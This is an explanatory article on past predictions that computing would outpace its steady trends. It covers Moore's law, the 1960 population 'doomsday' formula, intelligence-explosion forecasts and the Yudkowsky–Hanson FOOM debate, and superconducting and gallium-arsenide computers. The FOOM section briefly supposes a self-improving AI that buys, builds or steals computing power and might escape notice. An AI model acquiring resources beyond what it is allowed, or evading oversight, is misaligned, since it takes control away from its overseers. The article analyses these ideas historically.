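# Predictions that computing would speed up beyond its steady trends, and how they fared

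## What a steady trend is, and what counts as a break from it

Over the past several decades, the number of components on a chip, the speed at which transistors switch, and the capacity of memory and disks have each gone through long periods of doubling at a fairly regular pace. The best known of these trends is Moore's law, which describes the number of components on a chip. In each decade, some experts have predicted that progress would soon become much faster, either because a new kind of device would replace the silicon chip or because machines would begin to improve themselves. Judging those predictions takes care, because a quantity that doubles every two years is already growing very fast, and "faster than that" can mean several different things.

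### Moore's law

An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer prints transistors, resistors and other components together, instead of wiring them up by hand. Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the few companies making such circuits in the early 1960s. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each component until too many chips come out defective, and then the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, reported that this number had been doubling roughly every year and saw no reason why the pace should not hold for at least ten more years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He was more confident about the near future and expected the rate to continue, "if not to increase", so the article that launched the most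 famous steady trend in technology also suggested that the trend might speed up.

Moore extrapolated ten doublings from only three. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The End of Moore's Law* that the graph has only four real data points (8, 16, 32 and 64 components, for the years 1962 to 1965). The other point, for 1959, is a single component from before integrated circuits existed. Moore's prediction still came close. Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that by 1975 Intel was preparing memory chips with about 32,000 components, half the number Moore predicted.

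In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore, by then at Intel, broke down the growth in chip complexity by cause. Doubling every year since 1959 would have raised complexity about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and a factor of about 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly avoiding wasted space between components. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because the newest memory design, the charge-coupled device, already packed its components in a tight grid. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

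Over sixteen years, larger chips had supplied a little over four doublings, finer lines five, and cleverness between six and seven. Without cleverness, about nine doublings remain, or one every 1.7 years, which Moore rounded to two. The charge-coupled memory that prompted the revision proved too error-prone to sell, but microprocessors have kept to roughly the two-year pace since the early 1970s, according to IEEE Spectrum. A smooth trend can thus be the sum of several others, and its slope changes when one of them ends or a new one begins.

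### Four forecasts about a straight line

The doubling time of a steadily growing quantity is the time it takes to double, and a shorter doubling time means faster progress. On an ordinary graph, such a quantity looks flat for a long while and then seems to shoot up near the final year, whichever year that is, so the apparent upturn isn't evidence that growth has sped up. On a logarithmic scale, each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor (each notch on Moore's 1965 graph was one doubling), so growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

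A forecaster can make one of four predictions about a steady trend. The first is that it will continue. The second is that it will flatten or end, as Brooks says of Moore's law. He compares a digital circuit to a table that either has a pile of sand on it or doesn't: one can keep halving the pile and the answer stays readable, until only one grain is left. The third is a level jump, in which an invention delivers a large gain once and growth then returns to its old rate, so the line moves up and continues parallel to its earlier path. The fourth is an upward slope change, a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. Only the fourth is a prediction of a breakout, because a level jump, however valuable, leaves the doubling time unchanged.

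A jump can be hard to tell from a change in slope. For example, two quantities might both start at 1 and double every two years. After year 4, the first starts doubling every year. The second keeps doubling every two years but also jumps eightfold during year 7.

| Year | Old trend continues | One eightfold jump | Doubling time falls to one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
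| 8 | 16 | 128 | 64 |
| 10 | 32 | 256 | 256 |
| 12 | 64 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

Someone who took a single reading in year 10 would find 256 in either case, eight times the old trend, and could not tell which had happened. A reading in year 8 would be misleading, because the quantity that jumped is then ahead of the one that has really broken from its trend. By year 12 the two differ by a factor of two, which is still a small gap. Moore's 1975 forecast was off by the same factor, and most people count it a success. If measurements can be off by that much, an observer would have to wait until about year 14, seven years after the jump, to be reasonably sure. Several readings along the way would help much more than one precise reading at the end, because the two cases differ in their growth rate after the surprise.

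### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

A slope change like this puts the quantity on a new, steeper straight line. Some of the predictions go further and have the doubling time shrink repeatedly. Two short equations show the difference.

In steady growth the increase per year is proportional to the amount already there:

dx/dt = kx

Steady exponential growth follows x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting amount, k is the constant growth rate and t is time. The doubling time is 0.693/k, whatever the date or the size of x. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by about 41 percent each year. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

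Now let the growth rate itself rise in proportion to x, so that twice as much of the thing grows at twice the percentage rate:

dx/dt = kx²

Here the reciprocal, 1/x, falls by the same amount k every year. Anything that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date. Call the date T. Then

x = 1/(k(T − t))

and as 1/x goes to zero, x goes to infinity. The doubling time is always half of the time left. With 64 years to go the quantity doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8, and it fits infinitely many doublings into the 64 years. On a logarithmic scale the curve bends upward all the way. Mathematicians call such a date a singularity. Nothing physical can follow the equation all the way there, so a forecaster who uses it also needs some idea of where it will stop applying.

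The standard example comes from demography. Biologists usually assume that a population's growth slows as its numbers rise, because animals compete for food. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, all in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought humans might be different. Because people communicate and form coalitions, a larger population is better at protecting itself from natural hazards, so growth per head might rise with numbers. They fitted the relationship between growth and population size to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Growth was proportional to population raised to the power 2.01, almost exactly the x² of the equation above. Their formula gives the population as roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until it becomes infinite, which happens in 2026.87, give or take five and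 a half years. The formula missed the estimates by about 7 percent on average.

That decimal falls in mid-November, and von Foerster and his coauthors chose Friday the 13th. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) notes that the day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* made clear when the paper came out that he did not expect people to multiply without limit. The date has now passed, and researchers marked it with a conference in Vienna on the end of the world (Hindustan Times, *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*, 2026).

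### When population left the curve, and why

The 1960 formula gives about 54 billion people for the middle of 2023, when the actual population was 8.06 billion. Published sources disagree about when population and the formula diverged. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) says population fell behind from about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994.

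Much of the disagreement comes from not separating the size of the population from its growth rate. The formula implies growth of about 1.5 percent a year in 1963. Actual growth peaked that year, at 2.1 percent in FRED's *Population Growth for World* and 2.3 percent in Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023). The formula's growth rate kept climbing and passed that peak between 1980 and 1984, depending on the series, so by then at the latest it was wrong. But the actual population had pulled ahead of the formula in the 1960s and took years to lose that lead. It reached five billion in 1987, when the formula gives only 4.7 billion. Anyone who checked only the population's size would have thought the theory was holding up well some two decades after the acceleration it depended on had stopped.

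Population growth slowed because people began to have fewer children. Until about 1700, very high child mortality cancelled out high fertility. Then health improved and deaths fell while births stayed high, so the population grew rapidly. Later fertility fell too, and it has now halved worldwide. Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition, and Our World in Data notes that they expected the slowdown. Growth is now 0.9 percent a year. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that a larger and better-connected population would keep raising its own growth rate. Population and its growth rate did rise together for a time, but much of the gain came from preventing early deaths, and that source shrinks as fewer early deaths remain. In 1975 Moore found the same problem with gains from cleverness, which shrank as less remained to improve.

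A close fit to past population data did not show when growth would depart from the trend. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" argued that its prediction was safe because the date lay only 4 percent beyond its last data point. That is true in calendar years, but its record from the time of Christ to 1958 covers fewer than five doublings, while the stretch from 1958 to the singularity contains infinitely many. The paper also claimed that Elizabeth I, given the equation and the evidence of her day, could have predicted the date to within 110 years. Yakovenko, using estimates that go back to 10,000 BCE, finds that the curve that best fits the data up to 1700 reaches infinity in 3130. Around 1700 the yearly increase quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Only the data from then until 2000 follow the steep curve, for which he finds a singularity in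 2030. The population record therefore contains a real acceleration beyond the earlier trend, which extrapolating the earlier curve would not have revealed. The faster growth lasted three centuries and then ended.

The data don't determine the date of the singularity well. Johansen and Sornette had earlier fitted curves with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 to population data up to 2000, and all three gave exponents close to that of the simple law. Yakovenko suggests plotting the reciprocal of population, because growth of this kind then appears as a straight line falling to zero and any departure is easy to see. The points bend away from the line after 2000. His replacement curve peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030. That already looks too low, since at the present increase of 69 million a year the world would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The United Nations expects a peak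 of about 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

### Which quantity is supposed to break out

A breakout has to be judged on a particular measure, because two measures of the same machine can behave differently. Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were cheaper and faster and used less power. Then, with transistors below about 100 nanometres, current began to leak through switches that were supposed to be off. Engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage, and shrinking transistors stopped making them faster, though it still made them cheaper. Mack explains in IEEE Spectrum that each transistor took up about 25 percent less area every year, while finished silicon became about 10 percent more expensive per unit of area, so the price of a transistor still fell by roughly 17 percent a year. Similarly, the speed of hard disks improved far more slowly than the other measures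 of storage, which the Computer History Museum's *Moore’s “Law” prevails for 50 years* attributes to the mechanical movement of the disk and its arm.

The evidence on artificial intelligence uses several measures, which also don't always move together. Price-performance is the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Capability scores rate what the finished system can do, either by combining its results on many tests or by the length of the tasks it can complete. A better algorithm can raise a capability score even when chips and budgets stay the same. Flawed tests can also raise the score of a system that has not improved.

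Training compute can also grow faster because developers spend more, since it is roughly a developer's spending multiplied by price-performance. If price-performance doubles every two years and the budget stays fixed, training compute also doubles every two years. If the developer then starts doubling its budget every year, training compute doubles every eight months, even though the chips are improving no faster than before. The trend in training compute does become steeper, but only for as long as the budget keeps doubling every year.

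## The written predictions that machines would speed up their own improvement, 1959 to 2008

The population formula of 1960 assumed that growth feeds on itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good had applied the same idea to machines a year earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He expected people to use the first sufficiently capable machine to design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would then occur and that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

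Before Good, the historian Henry Adams had already predicted runaway progress. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended his "Law of Acceleration" to thought. In 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Good proposed a cause for the acceleration, which Adams had treated as a law of nature. Over the next half century, three others worked from the same cause and predicted dates for the acceleration: Ray Solomonoff, who studied the mathematics of machine learning, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

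### Why better machines should arrive faster

Good set out the first premise in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The premise is true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine or how much better its designs would be.

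For improvement to speed up, better designers must also get results sooner. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, supported this with an analogy from biology. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out actions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such trials much faster still would bring as sharp a break with the human past as humans made with the lower animals.

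The gains then have to reach the designers, and the forecasters differed on how. In Good's account, machines designed cleverer machines. In a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, artificial researchers thought faster because they ran on faster computers. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) argued that cheaper hardware would let the same budget buy more artificial researchers. He expected the first very intelligent machine to be expensive to train and the next one very cheap, because its owners could copy the first machine's memory. Vinge thought the process might start without a thinking machine, since large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvements to the human brain might also produce greater-than-human intelligence.

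Finally, each improvement must not be so much harder than the last that the extra difficulty cancels the extra ability. The argument depends on this premise, but the forecasters gave it the least support. Good discussed it in answer to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a 1962 passage in which Good made a similar guess starting from a less intelligent machine. Good wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Many times that expense would probably buy the intelligence of a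 baby, and a small percentage more would buy that of the baby Newton. He offered these as guesses and cited no measurements of how difficulty rises with ability.

By 1985 a few people had tried to make programs improve themselves, with discouraging results. Solomonoff reported that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver, one of the earliest AI programs, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko succeeded in several problem areas, but Lenat had not been able to get it to devise good rules of thumb for itself. He remained optimistic and kept working on it. These failures suggest that a program can be useful in several fields and still be unable to improve itself, but they don't refute Good, because the machine he had in mind was far more capable than these programs.

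### How fast the doubling times would shrink

Yudkowsky's 1996 version is the easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that artificial researchers of human ability then take over, running on the very computers they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The total is

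2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings the machines are 1,024 times as fast, and all the remaining doublings fit into the next day and a half. On the old trend, four years would have made them four times as fast.

The series depends on changing the meaning of "two years" from calendar time to two years of thinking, which a faster machine finishes sooner. That is reasonable if chip development consists only of thinking. The series also assumes that the thousandth improvement takes no more thought than the first.

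Solomonoff's version has more moving parts. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines together, with c = 1 when only the humans are at work. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units such that R = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Then

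dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation says that the community grows by whatever the budget buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so that the human community alone halves the cost of computing every four years. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = R + (A/2)(c² − 1)

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and the research community follows the same law that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to population. It reaches infinity on a definite date for any budget above zero. By Solomonoff's figures, this takes 4.6 years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Raising the budget a hundredfold, from an R of 0.01 to 1, brings the date forward by only 17 years.

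Solving the equation for his preferred case, R = 0.1, shows how the speed-up would unfold:

| Years elapsed | Research community (humans alone = 1) | Time for the cost of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 8.1 | 4 | 1 year |
| 9.6 | 8 | 6 months |
| 10.3 | 16 | 3 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 15 days |

By the last row, computing is about 8,700 times cheaper than at the start. If its price had halved every four years, it would have been less than seven times cheaper. The community takes nearly half of the eleven years to double for the first time, so someone who tracked prices would have several years of warning.

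Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, and expected only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. He also said the weakest part of the model was its assumption that costs would keep falling. Until then, that had required one radically new technology after another: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then large-scale integrated circuits. He foresaw several successors, but wrote that for the ones after those "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

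The second equation is also weak because Solomonoff assumed a human community of fixed size when he set the value of A. If the number of computer scientists was growing while the halving time stayed at four years, then progress was not proportional to their number, and the equation was wrong even for a community without machines.

### The dates and what became of them

Solomonoff based his date on the price of hardware. He guessed that a machine with the computing power of a human brain would cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand of them, roughly enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, the total would fall about a thousandfold over forty years, to 100 million dollars in 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on would make R equal to 0.1 and put the "infinity point" about 11 years later,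 around 2036.

Vinge also used a steady trend to date the break he predicted. Progress in computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and largely on that basis he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

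| Forecast | What speeds progress up | Date | Stated confidence | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain designs better machines | About 1972 to 1989 (20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½) | "Odds on" within 100 years; the dates are his guess if so | Dates passed; the 100 years run to 2059 |
| Good, 1962 | A machine learns its own construction and designs a larger, cheaper one | 1978 | A guess, "for what it is worth" | Passed |
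| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine designs better ones | Within the twentieth century | "More probable than not" | Passed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1984 to 2004 | 1994, give or take ten years | Passed |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers | About 2036 | "Very likely" at least hundredfold growth in the last 11 years | Open |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence drives progress | 2005 to 2030 | "Surprised" by any date outside the range | Open until the end of 2030 |
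| Yudkowsky, 1996 and 2001 | Artificial researchers run on the computers they improve | 2005 to 2020 (guess of 2001) | Probably 2008 or 2010 | Passed |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One AI repeatedly improves itself | None given | "Likely" at some point | Open, with no deadline |

The predicted explosion did not happen by any of the deadlines that have passed so far. Good's central date slipped 15 years in 11, from 1979 in the 1959 report to 1994 by 1970. Muehlhauser quotes the 1962 and 1970 dates among many other early forecasts, and he finds that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to realise how hard the problem was. Even in 1970, Good was bolder than most of his contemporaries. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

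The most dramatic forecast of the period may not be genuine, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers expected. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. It would then educate itself to genius level in a few months, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser doubts the article's reporting in general because he found so many errors in it, such as "Ronald" for Alan Turing's first name.

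A missed deadline counts against the forecaster's estimate of when a capable enough machine would exist. It is much weaker evidence about what such a machine would do, because nobody had built one by the date. In 1959 Good treated the two questions separately, guessing at the date but calling it clear that an explosion would follow. A missed date therefore could not refute his argument, but four missed dates from one author also gave his readers no information about whether the explosion was plausible.

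Solomonoff's date is hard to check even now that his starting year has passed, because it requires that ten thousand dollars buy as much computing as a human brain performs, and experts have disagreed enormously about how much that is. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which a minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match it in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. The two minorities' estimates differ by a factor of ten million, or 93 years of progress at Solomonoff's rate.

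In a note at the end of the paper, Solomonoff conceded that his price for a brain-sized machine might be three to ten times too low, which would delay the start by 6 to 13 years. He thought he might also have overestimated how many brain-equivalents it would take to do the work of the whole community, which could offset the first error. The parts of one large machine could share everything they knew, whereas human scientists communicate slowly and mostly in words.

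### Signs to watch for on the way

Good expected very little warning before an intelligence explosion. In 1959 he thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones. He valued simulating intelligence on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

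Vinge also expected the final event to be sudden, perhaps surprising even the researchers who triggered it, but he listed symptoms that should appear beforehand. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs. A steadily smaller elite would do the truly productive work, and the long-predicted technological unemployment would finally arrive. New ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would soon become commonplace. Vinge thought ideas that once took decades to spread now took about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. He expected other creative people to find, as science-fiction writers already had, that their most careful extrapolations soon ended in something unknowable.

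None of these symptoms comes with a number, and most would also appear if computing simply continued on its steady trend. Machines that get cheaper by the same percentage every year will also take over more demanding jobs, and a growing internet spreads ideas faster even if no machine designs its successor. The list therefore doesn't distinguish a falling doubling time from a constant one.

Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came, and this prediction was easier to test. He wrote that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The world would have very powerful hardware, but nothing would ever "wake up" on it, and technical progress would end.

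One of those curves did level off at about that time, when making transistors smaller stopped making them faster. But the cause was leaking current, which had little to do with the difficulty of design, so the sign was not informative even though it appeared on schedule.

### Computers were already helping to design chips

By 1993, when Vinge wrote, software for computer-aided design and symbolic mathematics had relieved people of what he called "most low-level drudgery". Engineers were using one generation of computers to design the next, which is a weak version of the loop Good described. Yet chips kept to roughly the two-year doubling they had followed since the early 1970s. If better machines speed up the design of better machines, the doubling time should have been shrinking for decades. This objection is the most serious of the early ones because it rests on a long record and needs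 no assumption about machines that don't exist yet.

The usual reply is that people were still doing the steps that limited the overall speed. Good had described the division of labour in 1965, with the machine better at fast and accurate routine calculation and people better at imagination. If the human part takes up a tenth of the original time, even infinitely fast software can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. The limit goes away only when machines take over that last tenth. On this view, the first decades of computer-aided design are weak evidence of what happens once people are no longer involved.

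The reply explains why the line did not shoot upward but not why it stayed straight, since automating even half of the work should have shortened the doubling time noticeably. The most likely explanation is that the work was growing too. A chip with a thousand times as many components takes more effort to design, and better tools may have absorbed most of the increase. Vinge assumed something like this in his sign of failure, since he thought the hardware curves would flatten without further automation of design. Computers may well have been speeding up chip design all along, but only enough to keep the trend steady.

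This keeps the feedback loop in the argument, but it requires accepting that each doubling is harder than the last. If the difficulty rises as fast as the designers' ability, then fully automated research would also produce a straight line. The argument for an explosion depends on ability rising faster than difficulty, and nobody could observe whether it would until machines did the whole job.

Some of the remaining steps are also physical. A chip company has to build equipment, process silicon and test the results, and a machine that thinks a thousand times faster does not make a furnace heat a thousand times faster. Suppose that such steps take 6 of the 24 months in each doubling and never get shorter, while the other 18 months halve every time. The doubling time then falls from 24 months to 15, 10½, 8¼ and so on, approaching 6. This is a real breakout, since progress becomes four times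 as fast as before, but it leads to a new steady trend. Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity in four years only because it includes no steps of fixed length.

### One runaway project or a faster economy

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts about where a speed-up would start. They debated it in person in 2011, and both added further material up to 2013. Both thought that machine intelligence would make growth much faster than it is now, so both were predicting a breakout. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project was likely at some point to go "FOOM", improving itself within weeks or even hours until it was far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson expected the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, because he thought no single project could do all the necessary work alone.

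Neither gave a narrow date. Yudkowsky had picked out 2008 and 2010 seven years earlier, but now said "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". Later readers can therefore mainly check side predictions about how AI would develop. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, goes through the 700-page record of the debate and scores these predictions one at a time.

Several of the predictions concern whether improvements would stay inside the project that made them. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that AI projects used incompatible designs, so it was hard to imagine moving knowledge or improvements from one to another. He therefore expected an AI's gains to benefit only that AI. Hanson answered that most technologies begin in many forms and then converge on a few that work. By 2023 most of the field had converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. An improvement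 to the transformer can help with speech, images and text, and engineers can combine two differently tuned versions of the same image model by averaging their internal numbers. The scorer clearly favors Hanson on these points.

How fast a surge could be depends partly on hardware. If an AI needs only a better algorithm, it might improve enormously overnight on the computer it already has. If it needs much more computing power, it has to buy, build or steal machines, which takes longer and is more likely to attract notice. Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly one from 1996. Hanson thought that AI advanced mainly when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

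The following decade supported Hanson's view. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program usually credited with starting the modern boom in neural networks, succeeded largely because graphics chips let its makers train a far bigger network in a week. The computing power that developers used for training then doubled about every six months until 2020. Yudkowsky has since attributed this to the limits of the researchers, not to anything fundamental about computing. He may be right, since a much better designer might need far less computing power than people did. But anyone who had relied on his view in 2008 would have badly underestimated how much computing power AI research would come to require.

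Yudkowsky did better than Hanson on two other questions. After Eurisko, Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge to build on, so he began entering a vast store of common knowledge by hand into a system called Cyc. Hanson found this promising. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained no knowledge of the real world, only English words in a tidy structure, and later AI systems have not needed it. He also expected AI to arrive before anyone could scan a human brain and run it on a computer, whereas Hanson thought brain emulation was slightly more likely to come first. AI has advanced a great deal, while as of 2023 emulation looked as distant as it had in 2008.

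In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a good design can do without the knowledge people have built up over centuries, which Hanson had called essential. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly. Language models later supported Hanson's side, since developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

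They also disagreed about how many discoveries AI still needed to match human ability. Yudkowsky guessed about ten important insights, or perhaps only one or two, while Hanson expected thousands of small ones. The scorer leans towards Hanson here too, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a hundred small changes.

The scorer judges Hanson's record slightly better overall, but allows that other weightings could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Yudkowsky has claimed the opposite, saying that the generality of simple systems such as GPT-3 supported his side of the argument and went even further than he had argued. The scorer searched the debate for that prediction and did not find it clearly stated.

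One reviewer thought the scoring misjudged the current evidence at several points. None of the scored items is the surge itself, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence about whether one AI could outpace everyone else. Another reviewer was harder on both debaters, arguing that if people still seriously dispute how a prediction turned out after its time has passed, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting.

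## Case histories of devices expected to outrun silicon

Good and Vinge expected computing to speed up because machines would become better designers. Engineers often expected it for the simpler reason that a laboratory had built a switch that ran much faster than the silicon transistor, or was expected to. This has happened several times since the 1950s. These predictions are easier to check than those about machine intelligence because people built the switches, measured them and tried to make computers out of them.

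### IBM's superconducting computer

Some metals lose all electrical resistance within a few degrees of absolute zero. In 1955 Dudley Buck of MIT presented the cryotron, a switch in which a current in one wire destroys this superconductivity in another. IBM had about 100 people working on a cryotron computer by the end of 1956. The US National Security Agency (NSA) later helped pay for the work, as part of a project to make computers a thousand times faster. *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) recounts that some cryotrons were up to 100 times slower than expected, and that IBM never learned to reliably make chips full of working ones. IBM gave up on the cryotron in 1965.

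By then IBM had a second candidate. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student at Cambridge, had calculated that a current can cross a very thin insulating layer between two superconductors without any voltage. Above a certain current a voltage appears, so the device, called a Josephson junction, works as a switch. Juri Matisoo began making these junctions at IBM in 1964, partly with equipment left over from the cryotron project. Within two years he had one that switched in less than a nanosecond (a billionth of a second).

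The junctions also gave off very little heat, which mattered almost as much as their speed. *Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986) reports that an ordinary computer of the time spent more than 40 percent of each cycle waiting for signals to travel along its wiring. Engineers could not shorten the wiring by packing the chips closer together, because the chips would overheat. A Josephson gate used about a thousandth of the power of a semiconductor device, so the whole machine could be tiny.

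The project grew to about 125 people in the early 1980s and cost about $20 million a year, a quarter of it from the NSA. The historian Cyrus Mody puts the total at roughly a quarter of a billion dollars in today's money (Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*). In October 1982 *National Geographic* described a refrigerated supercomputer the size of a grapefruit that would carry out 60 million instructions a second, ten times as many as fast computers then could. IBM's Lewis Branscomb told the reporter he would have to wait until the 1990s to hear whether it would matter commercially. IBM hoped to have a prototype in a few years.

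IBM's own forecast was more modest. In 1980 a committee under the physicist Emerson Pugh estimated how far silicon would improve over the next 15 years and whether Josephson chips could improve faster. It concluded that a Josephson chip might someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip that used the same power. Silicon circuits had also shrunk further without overheating than anyone had expected when the project began. Robert Gunther-Mohr, a physicist at IBM, wrote to the director of research that an at most threefold lead was "an insufficient justification" for carrying on without major changes. At the end of the year, 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the project. Joseph Logue, one of the other three, thought it was so badly managed that nobody could tell whether the technology was at fault, and IBM gave him two years to find out.

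### What stopped the machine

The individual gates were very fast, taking as little as 13 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to switch in test chains. The team also ran a signal along the slowest path of the planned computer, across three chips, with a cycle time of 3.7 nanoseconds, close to the target. But the computer's fast memory wasn't ready, so the test replaced it with a length of wire that delayed the signal by one nanosecond. IBM needed a memory chip that stored about 4,000 bits and could return any of them within roughly a nanosecond, but its laboratories in New York and Zurich never managed a robust design.

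Resetting the gates was also a problem. A Josephson gate that has switched stays on until its current stops, so IBM ran the computer on an alternating current that passed through zero at the end of every cycle. If the current reversed too quickly, a few gates failed to reset. Gallagher and colleagues explain that this made a cycle of much less than one nanosecond look impractical, and one nanosecond is 77 times the gate delay. Random heat noise could also flip a gate by accident unless the gate carried at least about 100 microamps, however small the junction, so engineers could not keep lowering the current as they shrank the circuits.

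Critics had long argued that nobody could make such thin insulating layers precisely enough for computer chips, but by mid-1983 IBM's development line had met most of its targets. Hayakawa reports that few of the chips made from lead alloys worked, but IBM's line had moved to niobium, a much harder metal.

When Pugh repeated his comparison in 1983, even the optimistic estimates had worsened for the Josephson computer. IBM cancelled it on 23 September. Even with the memory problem solved, IBM expected only a threefold lead over silicon at launch and a smaller lead after that.

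Japanese laboratories carried on and solved part of the memory problem. In 1988 Fujitsu demonstrated a 4,000-bit Josephson memory and a simple processor that Tech Monitor described as 25 times faster than its silicon counterparts. But by then IBM had built a slightly larger memory in ordinary silicon that responded in less than a nanosecond at room temperature. The Japanese government's project ended in 1989, and according to Mody it reached the same conclusion as IBM.

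### Gallium arsenide and the Cray-3

Gallium arsenide can outpace silicon without refrigeration because electrons move through it more easily even at room temperature. In *The Limits of Chip Technology*, Lindsay (1993) gives delays of about 50 picoseconds for the best laboratory gates in CMOS, the low-power silicon circuitry now used in most chips, and 10 picoseconds for gallium arsenide. But in 1984, in *Engineering limits on computer performance*, Seitz and Matisoo put the hoped-for speed advantage of complete gallium arsenide computers at only about a factor of two. Matisoo, who had started IBM's Josephson work, was by then managing a silicon technology department.

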